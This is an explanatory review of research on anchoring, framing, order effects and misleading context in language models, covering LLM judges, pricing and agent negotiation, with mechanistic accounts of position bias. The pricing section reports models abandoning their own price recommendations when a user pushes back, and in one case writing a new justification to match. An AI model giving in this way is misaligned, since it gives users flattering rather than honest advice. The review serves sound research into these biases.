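Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis before they collect data. They can also register a whole grid of set-ups and commit to reporting all of it. The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that this is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Anyone can cheaply repeat such an experiment, but doing so doesn't reveal how many other versions the researchers tried before the one they published.

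### Models released in 2026

Jhang preregistered a test of models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Only the anchors presented as random numbers are a test for bias.

Jhang dropped the anchoring results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash from the formal analysis because, in trial runs, both models could already answer too many of the obscure questions for a useful test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, remained in the analysis, and neither showed statistically reliable anchoring on the random number. Jhang points out that this doesn't establish that the effect is absent.

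Jhang's index uses logarithms, so it can be converted into ratios. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. The average index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, so its answers were typically about 3 per cent higher after the high anchor than after the low one. For Qwen3 8B, a small model run with reasoning switched off, the index was 0.946. Its answers were typically 2.15 times as high after the high anchor, so it came close to repeating the random number.

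The difference between the two models depended on the form of the reply. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for Qwen3 8B fell to 0.338 and the index for gpt-oss-120b rose to 0.197, which shrank the gap from about 0.9 to 0.14.

The low figure for gpt-oss-120b may not mean that it resists anchors in general. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the same model on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities, which no model could know. Its median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. Naming the anchoring effect in the prompt did not reduce it. On 3 to 4 per cent of the questions about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

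Repeating the anchor can be reasonable when the quantity is invented, since the prompt gives no other information. People usually know a little about the quantity and rely partly on the anchor, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* finds this intermediate case missing.

An average index of 0.3 could come from a model that moves 30 per cent of the way to the anchor on every question, as the comparison with people suggests, or from one that repeats the anchor on three questions in ten and ignores it on the other seven. In the second case, the average index would equal the share of questions anchored. The two figures are close for most models in the comparison half of SynAnchors: 0.278 and 31.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.340 and 36.7 per cent for GPT-4o, and 0.606 and 63.0 per cent for Mistral. Other patterns could produce the same match, and only the results for individual questions could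 show which one is right. But if models mostly either repeat the anchor or ignore it, a lower average may just mean that a model knows more of the answers.

Resistance to an anchor may depend more on a model's confidence than on its knowledge. Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident in a wrong answer and can follow one when they are unsure of a right answer.

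### Why finished models can't show the effect of training

The newer and larger models in these studies generally anchor less, but nearly all of them were tested only after the training that turned them into assistants, so the results give little evidence of whether that training reduced anchoring. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct anchored on 34.7 per cent of the SynAnchors questions. Without the rate for its base model, this figure can't show whether post-training reduced or increased the effect.

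Comparing different finished models doesn't solve this. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B differ in size, training text and every stage of post-training, so any of these could explain the gap between them. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show the effect of training with automatically checked answers alone, because DeepSeek also used reward models based on human preferences.

The untuned models in Valencia-Clavijo's study can't serve as a baseline for the SynAnchors models, because both the models and the questions differ. SynAnchors compares models before and after training only for its fine-tuning remedy, which trained them to imitate unbiased conversations and didn't use human preferences.

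## Other ways irrelevant context changes a model's answer

Irrelevant text can change a model's answer even when it contains no number. A model's answer can change when a false passage appears among search results, when a 60 per cent chance of success is described as a 40 per cent chance of failure, when the right option moves from A to B, or when the prompt includes a hint at an answer. Models also make the opposite error of keeping to what they learned in training when the prompt contains better information.

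### Bad passages among good ones

Many programs search for documents and put them in the model's prompt, but the search often returns bad documents along with good ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*. They built a set of 7,607 questions paired with accurate passages and four kinds of inappropriate text: private data, fake news, hate speech and false facts. In one test, each prompt contains twenty passages, and the number of bad ones varies. The passages rotate through all positions so that their order doesn't affect the result. GPT-4o grades each response on agreement with a reference answer and on freedom from the bad material, and response quality is the average of the two grades.

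A single fake-news passage among accurate ones lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23 per cent. For Qwen2, a small open model, quality was 74.1 with no bad passages, 61.9 with one and 47.8 with nineteen. The first bad passage lowered quality by 12.2 points, almost as much as the 14.1 points for the next eighteen combined.

Wang and colleagues describe this pattern with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory from the 1970s of how animals learn to associate signals, such as a bell, with food. After one more experience of signal i, its strength of association V changes by

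ΔVᵢ = αᵢ × β × (λ − Vᵢ − γ × the sum of the other strengths).

Here α is how noticeable the signal is, β is the animal's rate of learning, and λ is the greatest total strength possible. The weight γ on the other signals is normally 1. The bracket measures how much remains to be learned, so if a bell already predicts food perfectly, an animal learns nothing from a light that comes on at the same time.

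In the version for language models, Vᵢ is the probability that the model bases its response on passages of type i. These probabilities add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the other strengths total 1 − Vᵢ. The equation then reduces to

ΔVᵢ = k × (1 − Vᵢ),

where k combines the constants. If k is 0.2, the first fake-news passage raises the probability of a response based on fake news from 0 to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36 and the third to 0.49. The probabilities for the other types shrink in proportion. Wang and colleagues estimated the constants by regression on responses to one set of prompts, then used the equation to predict the rest of the curve. They report a close match for three models.

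The equation describes the results better than it explains them, because many formulas with an adjustable constant would produce a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The link with animal learning is also loose. If γ has its usual value of 1 and the strengths already add up to λ, the bracket is zero and nothing changes, so the adapted version works only because γ can take other values. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an animal learns over many experiences, while a language model reads all twenty passages in one prompt. The grading may also contribute to the steep start, since one false claim can spoil a response, and a second would not make it much worse.

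Most of these bad passages are false or harmful, which is a stronger disturbance than irrelevance. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues that added passages to questions models could already answer correctly. With a passage added, the models failed to give the correct answer in over 60 per cent of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* might fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry.

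### The same facts as a gain or a loss

People often choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses, which psychologists call the framing effect. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether this framing changes the advice models give. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, such as whether to have a treatment. Each scenario appeared with four probabilities of success and in three wordings, making 2,880 prompts. The gain wording might mention an "80% chance of success" and the loss wording a "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

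The answer differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4 per cent of cases, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63 per cent. In 92 per cent of the changes, the answer moved from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no when the wording changed from gain to loss, so changed answers were nearly always less favorable under the loss wording. GPT-4o mini changed its answer in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 33 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 per cent.

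The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. The loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 per cent, but by only 0.11 when it was 80 per cent. The loss wording gives the chance of failure, which is 80 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. The difference may arise because models respond to the size of the number next to the bad outcome, which would make this effect closely related to anchoring.

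Loss wording can also make models take more risks. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used the classic form of the problem, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One option saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The loss version describes the first option as 400 people certainly dying. All six models chose the safe option less often in the loss versions, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who attached the loss to the action the user was considering, because here the certain loss makes the safe option look bad.

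Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four cards with more information about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which favored the safe option in both versions, so the drop in GPT-4.1's gap doesn't prove that more information removes the framing effect.

Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answer without adding any framing, so *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used plain paraphrases as a baseline for measuring the effect of framing. Three small open models changed their decision in 36 to 47 per cent of cases when the scenario emphasized values that favored the other option, compared with 18 to 22 per cent after a paraphrase. Making the consequences more vivid had no more effect than a paraphrase.

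Some framing studies add information as well as changing the wording. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews and added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. For example, "I won the highest prize" would become "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". All eleven models responded much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. But the loss of friends is a new fact, so a model that labels the longer sentence negative has not shown a bias in the sense used here.

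Chandramouli and Gernand also cite Ge and colleagues, who compared twenty models and found that conversational models were sensitive to framing but reasoning models weren't. As with anchoring, comparing finished models can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

### The order of examples and options

Some order effects are older than chat assistants. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) studied GPT-3, a base model, with prompts that contained a few worked examples before the real question. An example might pair the review "Subpar acting." with the label "negative". The paper identified three biases:

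- Majority-label bias favors the answer that appears most often in the examples.
- Recency bias favors answers near the end of the prompt.
- Common-token bias favors words that were frequent in the training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

Human feedback can't have caused these biases, because GPT-3 was trained without it. Unlike the others, the third bias comes from the training text rather than the prompt.

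Newer models still show order effects, though often smaller ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They ran the test four times, once with every correct answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. A model unaffected by position would get the same score each time. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scores in percentage points, with reasoning modes switched off.

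| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
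| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The trend is clear for the smallest model but weak beyond it. Averaged over the four conditions, the difference is 5.4 points for Qwen3 8B, 6.6 for the larger Qwen3 235B, and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Asking the model to reason step by step helps more consistently, although GPT-5.2 is an exception.

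Worked examples can make the problem much worse. With five examples, Qwen3 1.7B's score fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The answers to five examples can't be spread evenly over four letters, so majority-label bias may explain part of the increase.

As with anchoring, a small difference may also mean that a model knows the answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four models that detected position bias only when accuracy was roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Above that range, the models got nearly everything right wherever the correct option appeared. GPT-5.2's results in other languages fit this explanation. With step-by-step prompts, its difference was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, though the Chinese test was much smaller.

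The order of longer documents also affects a model's answers. When one of twenty documents contained the answer, moving that document changed accuracy in English by 2.1 to 6.8 points, depending on the model. Most models did worse when it was in the middle.

### Preferring memory to the prompt

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used the same set of facts to measure both overuse and neglect of the prompt. They first asked each model a question in several ways and kept the question only if the model answered consistently. They then supplied a passage that supported this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the model answers that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible rival explanation is the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one is a dance party.

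In one task, GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from a passage, but it still used its own knowledge. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed with it. In another task, it was told to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, but the passage still influenced its answers. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with a supporting passage, 71.8 with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7 with a plausible one.

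These errors are failures to follow instructions, not necessarily factual mistakes. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so without the instruction it would often be reasonable to take the passages seriously. When Sun and colleagues tried stronger and weaker instructions, the scores changed, but the ranking of the three kinds of passage stayed the same.

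### Why fixing one error can worsen the other

Adding an explanation to the contradictory passage improved results when the task was to follow the passage and worsened them when the task was to ignore it. Training can also help with one of these tasks and hurt the other. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes how fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer teaches it to rely on memory and ignore the prompt. To counter this, the paper proposes training on passages that contradict what the model knows and rewarding answers that match the passage.

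Suppose a developer applies this remedy with a passage that names the wrong director for *The Dark Knight*. Without the passage, the model would correctly answer "Christopher Nolan", but training rewards it for giving the name in the passage. If every training passage contains the rewarded answer, the model can succeed by always copying from the passage, without learning to check whether the passage is relevant. Later, a user asks the same question and the search returns a page about the 1989 film *Batman*. The model may now answer "Tim Burton", who directed that film, although it would have answered correctly before the training.

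Whether training a model to follow context more often reduces its errors depends on how often the context is misleading. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, 80 with a useful passage that it needs and 20 with a misleading passage on a question it could answer alone. If it follows any passage 60 per cent of the time, it ignores 32 useful passages and follows 12 misleading ones, for 44 errors. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent, it ignores 8 and follows 18, so the total falls to 26 even though the model now follows more misleading passages. With 20 useful passages and 80 misleading ones, the same training would raise the total from 56 errors to 74.

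Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They gave the small model Phi-2 three good passages and two fake-news passages per question. Its score for agreement with the reference answer rose from 48.5 without passages to 66.3 with them, but its score for avoiding bad material fell from 75.5 to 53.0.

A model can reduce both errors, following useless passages and ignoring useful ones, only by getting better at telling the two apart. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trains for this by pairing passages that contain enough information to answer with passages that don't. The reward favors answering in the first case and declining in the second, so the model can't do well by always following the passage or always ignoring it. Tests of human-feedback training need the same kind of pairing, because if every passage in a test is misleading, a model that ignores all passages will appear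 to have good judgment.

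## Anchoring when models judge, price and negotiate

People use language models to grade text, count mistakes, suggest prices and negotiate, and the prompts for these tasks often contain a number from someone else. Researchers have tested anchoring in all four tasks. Their studies are experiments on realistic tasks, and no well-known study measures anchoring in records of deployed systems.

### Judges that see an earlier score

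Companies often use one language model to score text that another has written. A text that scores too low may be revised and return to the judge with its earlier score still in the prompt. Some developers also train new models on such scores, so a judge's bias could carry over to those models.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The tasks covered summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The texts stayed the same in all three conditions:

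- The control prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt added a note that the text was a revision.
- The full-metadata prompt added the revision note, an attempt number and a prior score below 4.

The prompt presented the prior score as genuine, but it was a random number and gave no evidence about the text. Each model scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, which produced 185,271 valid responses. The table compares the full-metadata prompt with the control.

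| Model | Change in average score | Effect size (d) | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

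The effect size is the change in score divided by the typical spread of the scores. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest effect size because its scores vary little, although Claude's average fell much further. The 95 per cent interval for the change in score lies below zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. That model anchored on about a third of the SynAnchors questions, so a model's susceptibility on estimation questions may be a weak predictor of how it behaves as a judge.

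The large number of responses makes the results look more certain than they are, because the responses cover only 20 texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the texts rather than the individual responses, which made Claude's interval wide, from a fall of 0.25 to a fall of 1.14. The effect also varied by task, with an average fall of only 0.05 points in code review and 0.28 to 0.34 in the other three categories.

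### The number or the label around it

The full-metadata prompt differs from the revision prompt in its prior score, attempt number and layout. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with the control prompt, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full metadata. The revision note accounts for 0.20 of the fall, and the other 0.44 could come from the prior score, the attempt number or the layout. To isolate the effect of the prior score, the researchers would need a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the prior score.

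In the same test, GPT-4.1 seemed to respond to the presence of a failing prior score rather than its value. The first digit of the model's score was almost always 5 with the control prompt and 4 with the full metadata, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But the first digit is the same for 4.2 and 4.5, so smaller shifts would be missed, and on a summarization task GPT-4.1's score did rise by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

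A text that already scores 5 can only score lower, which might explain some of the falls. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked 60 combinations of model and text where the control score was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the limit of the scale isn't the whole explanation. But all the prior scores were below the acceptance threshold, so the study can't show whether a high prior score would raise the new one.

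### A check on company data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge 441 samples from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labeled each sample compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had already labeled the same samples, 222 wrongly and 219 correctly.

On the 222 errors, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 48 times with the control prompt, 51 times with the revision note, and 25 times when the metadata included the old, wrong label. When the researchers put a false label in the metadata for the other 219, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent, and 17 of the 167 previously correct judgments changed to the false label.

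Showing earlier labels does harm, but the test overstates how much, because every label it supplied was wrong. With the control prompt, GPT-4.1 was correct on 215 of the 441 samples (49 per cent). The older classifier was about as accurate, so giving its label some weight could be reasonable. The test doesn't show how often a correct earlier label would have prevented a new mistake. The stronger objection to showing the label is that a second check is of little use if it repeats the first.

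A warning to disregard the metadata worked on the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly. Accuracy was 74.4 per cent with and without the false label, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments changed to that label. The warning helped less on the classifier's errors, where the old label still cut the share corrected from 29.7 to 22.5 per cent.

The warning did not reduce the effect of the metadata on the summarization task. Full metadata lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.46 with the warning and by 0.43 without it, because the warning raised both the full-metadata score (from 3.82 to 4.04) and the control score (from 4.25 to 4.50). With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer made any difference, so a two-anchor index would have been about zero even though the metadata still lowered the score by nearly half a point.

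### A better count without better proofreading

Judges usually have no correct score to match, but an error counter does, and a prompt that gives away the number can make the counter look better than it is. Yang's essay test, called ErrorBench, measures this with a count score:

2 × the smaller of the reported and true counts ÷ (reported count + true count).

If a passage has four errors and a model reports six, the score is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. If the model reports four, the score is 1, even if none of the four is a real error.

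Without a number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many on average, and its count score was 0.58. When the prompt gave the true number, that score rose to 0.99, but a separate score for whether its descriptions matched the real errors stayed at 0.20. In a second test, Yang asked six models to write corrected versions of 83 passages. Stating the true number raised the count score by 0.22 on average, but raised the score for correct edits by only 0.04.

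A false error count in the prompt could improve the proofreading. When the prompt understated the number of errors by two, the description score rose for all six models, while the count score fell for five. The models reported fewer errors, and the description score penalizes a false report more than a missed error. When the models wrote out corrections, only three of the six improved.

Similar hints appear in real evaluations. Yang cites MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition to find errors in clinical notes, where the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline stated that each note had one error or none. This was accurate, but it also gave the model a maximum number of errors to report.

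### Suggested prices

A pricing question has no single correct answer, so a suggested figure can influence the response more. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a smartwatch, 20 times after a low anchor and 20 times after a high one. The anchoring index was 13.12 per cent for GPT-4o and 5.67 per cent for GPT-4.5. By the usual formula, anchors $100 apart would move GPT-4o's price by about $13. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price every time, whichever anchor they saw.

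These three models may have worked out a price from the product and ignored the anchor. They may instead have given a standard price for smartwatches, or rounded to a familiar figure and hidden a small shift. Twenty identical answers provide little more evidence than one, and a t-test can't compare two groups whose answers don't vary, because it divides by the variation. A better test would also change something that should affect the price, such as the production cost. If the price changed with the cost but not with the anchor, that would be good evidence of resistance to anchoring.

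Answers that don't vary can also be completely anchored. In Yang's study, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 repeated the inflated error count in all 123 passages.

A larger experiment had enough variation to show a shift. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) collected about 350,000 price recommendations, mostly for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Without a suggestion, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97, and both varied by about $5 from run to run. The researchers then added a suggested price to the prompt, attributed to one of seven sources, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. The table shows the average change in the recommended price across all the sources.

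| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| $65 / $58 (the model's own median) | +$0.49 | +$3.55 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's single-anchor index is 0.88 with an anchor of $70, 0.12 with $160 and less than 0.01 with $1,000. The smartwatch results might therefore have been quite different with other anchors.

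A colleague's suggestion can carry evidence, so some of this movement is reasonable. Claude lowered its price by $7.92 when McKinsey suggested $52, but by only $2.66 when an intern did. GPT-5.4 Mini's response to the $1,000 suggestion is harder to defend, because that price exceeds every range in the product brief. The $58 suggestion raised GPT-5.4 Mini's average to about $60.50, past the suggested price, so some of the change must come from the presence of a suggestion rather than a pull toward its value.

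The timing of the suggestion mattered more than its source. Claude recommended exactly $78 15 per cent of the time when that price appeared in the first prompt, and 97.5 per cent of the time when the user mentioned it only after Claude had answered and been asked "Are you sure?" In one conversation, Claude raised its price from $48 to $160 at an intern's suggestion and wrote a new justification to match. GPT-5.4 Mini adopted its equivalent suggestion, $70, in 32 per cent of conversations after one challenge. These changes look more like giving in to the user than anchoring, since both models had already given their own price.

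Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little or no consistent response to the suggestions. They left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unreliable and somewhat incoherent.

### Opening offers between model agents

The first offer in a negotiation is a likely anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist listings. In the baseline, the researchers gave neither side advice about anchoring. In the second condition, they instructed the seller to open above its target price, and in the third they also told the buyer about this tactic.

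Their objective measure is utility, which for the buyer is

(highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − target price).

The buyer's utility is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and negative if it pays more than its limit. For one apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Under the study's rule, these targets put the buyer's limit at $2,244, which the agents never saw. In the baseline, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and the agents agreed on $2,150, a buyer's utility of 0.13. With the tactic, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450, a utility of −0.29.

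Across four models, the tactic lowered the buyer's average utility by between 0.37 and 0.63, which means the price rose by 26 to 44 per cent of the gap between the two target prices. Telling the buyer about the tactic recovered only part of the loss.

The subjective measure is a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for people. When the seller used the tactic, GPT-4o paid more as the buyer but gave slightly higher ratings. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a large discount from a high opening price seems like a success, as it can for people. Asking a purchasing agent how the negotiation went could therefore fail to reveal an overpayment, though the ratings don't establish that a model feels satisfied.

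The paper concludes that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but its results differ between the two it tested, o1 and QwQ. The table shows how much utility each buyer lost compared with its own baseline.

| Buyer | Not told of the tactic | Told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without the information, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 with or without it. Alibaba built QwQ from Qwen2.5, so these two models are a closer comparison than o1 and GPT-4o. But QwQ also had further training, so its written reasoning may not be the only cause of its better results.

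The design also can't show that the opening offer changed the buyer's judgment. A seller's first price is a real signal of what the seller will accept, even though it is self-interested. The instruction may also have made the seller hold out for more in later rounds. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 but the agreed price rose by $300, more than a pull toward the opening price alone would produce.

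Other simulations find that early offers matter. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, report that agents could work out what the other side valued, but their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, the quantity in the buyer's opening offer correlated at 0.911 with the final quantity, though this could simply be because buyers who need more ask for more. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found a related order effect, in which agents favored the first proposal they received so strongly that a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer.

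Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to ordinary commerce. Claude agents made 186 deals on behalf of 69 employees, who then exchanged the real goods. Asking prices weren't randomized, so the project wasn't a test of anchoring. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, and almost all of this difference was associated with their higher asking prices, but they may also have been selling better items.

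An opening price can affect the final price without changing anyone's view of what an item is worth. In one of the negotiations, for example, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. If agents settle at the midpoint and the buyer's offer stays the same, every extra dollar in the asking price adds 50 cents to the final price.

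## What happens inside the model

A number in the prompt can change an answer only if information about it reaches the position where the model predicts the next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention carries that information. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's state, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on the states of other tokens, with weights that add up to 1. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the final token's state determines the score of each possible next token.

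Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the Gandhi prompt, the slot machine's 79 comes before the question, so the model's representation of the 79 can't reflect that the number is irrelevant to the question. Any filtering has to happen later, when the question's tokens attend to the 79.

### Why early text has an advantage

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that causal masking favors the start of the prompt, and that this advantage grows with the number of layers. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the first token makes up a third of the last token's state. In the second layer, the last token again attends equally to all three, but the first token now makes up half of the middle token's state as well as a third of the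 last token's, so its share of the last token's state rises to 61 per cent. After a third layer, it is nearly 80 per cent. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, this share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added, whatever the tokens mean.

Position encodings, which supply information about how far apart tokens are, can work against this. The simplest kind, a decay mask, multiplies the attention weight by e^(−m) for each extra token of distance. After t layers, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

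C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx),

where C(t + x, x) is the number of routes by which information can travel that distance. Extra layers add more long routes, while a larger m penalizes distance. The influence peaks at x = t ÷ (e^m − 1). If each token of distance halves the weight, e^m is 2 and the peak is about t tokens back, so it lies 12 tokens back with 12 layers and 48 back with 48. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

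Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label among eight labeled items. The right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the training data favored no position. Deeper networks still favored early items more, whichever encoding they used. The familiar pattern of models doing worst with information in the middle appeared only when the training data favored the first and last positions. In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, Xinyi Wu recommends that developers who know their data are biased fine-tune the model as well as adjust its design.

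Real models don't put nearly all their weight on the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute this to residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing state instead of replacing it. If every token in the three-token example keeps half of its old state in each layer, the last token's state after three layers comes 45 per cent from the first token, 25 per cent from the middle token and 30 per cent from itself, so the middle token now has the least influence.

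Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly each layer mixes in new information, then used those measurements to predict the influence of every prompt position in ten models, across three collections of text. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9 per cent of the prompt's length to match the measured influence, compared with 62 per cent for the attention-only theory. For some models, the predictions were close even though the calculation ignored the text's content. But the mixing strengths came from trained models, so training still helps to set the pattern.

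These results describe how a position in the prompt influences the model's output, regardless of what is written there. They don't explain why 79 raises an estimate and 64 lowers it, since both numbers appear in the same position in the slot machine sentence.

### Is the bias unavoidable?

Post-training changes a model's weights but normally leaves its causal mask alone. If the mask alone made anchoring unavoidable, human feedback could not remove it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make this stronger claim in *Bias by Necessity*. They argue that anchoring, order effects and primacy, the extra influence of early information, are mathematically necessary in models that write one token at a time. The argument has three assumptions:

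- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token attends to an earlier one.
- The model uses causal masking.
- Its output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

The first theorem concludes that there is some prompt x, some reordering x′ of its tokens and some output y for which

|P(y given x) − P(y given x′)| > 0.

The theorem is true but adds very little, because its third assumption is already close to the conclusion. A difference of any size counts, even a change in probability from 0.9000 to 0.9001, and it can go in either direction. In *Calibrate Before Use*, GPT-3, which uses causal masking, favored answers near the end of the prompt, but it would still have "primacy bias" under this definition. The theorem also covers orders that differ in meaning, such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which a useful model has to treat differently.

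A supporting lemma states that earlier tokens always receive more total attention. Its proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared. Suppose the second of three tokens attends only to itself, and the third attends only to the second. The first token receives one unit of attention, from itself, and the second receives two. This example satisfies the first two assumptions, the only ones the lemma requires, but contradicts its conclusion. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but they can be close enough to give the same result.

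According to the anchoring theorem, the answer must carry some information about the anchor. Attention from the question to the anchor doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can cancel the information it brings in. An answer that carries information about the anchor may also have moved away from it rather than toward it.

*Bias by Necessity* estimates that an answer from a typical 32-layer model carries at least 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats of information about the anchor, where 0.05 is the average attention to the anchor and 2 measures how varied its signal is. If an experiment uses two equally likely anchors, an answer that reveals exactly which one the model saw carries ln 2, or 0.69 nats. No answer in that experiment can carry more, so 3.2 can't be the minimum. *Bias by Necessity* calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it would require the answer to pick out one anchor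 from about 25.

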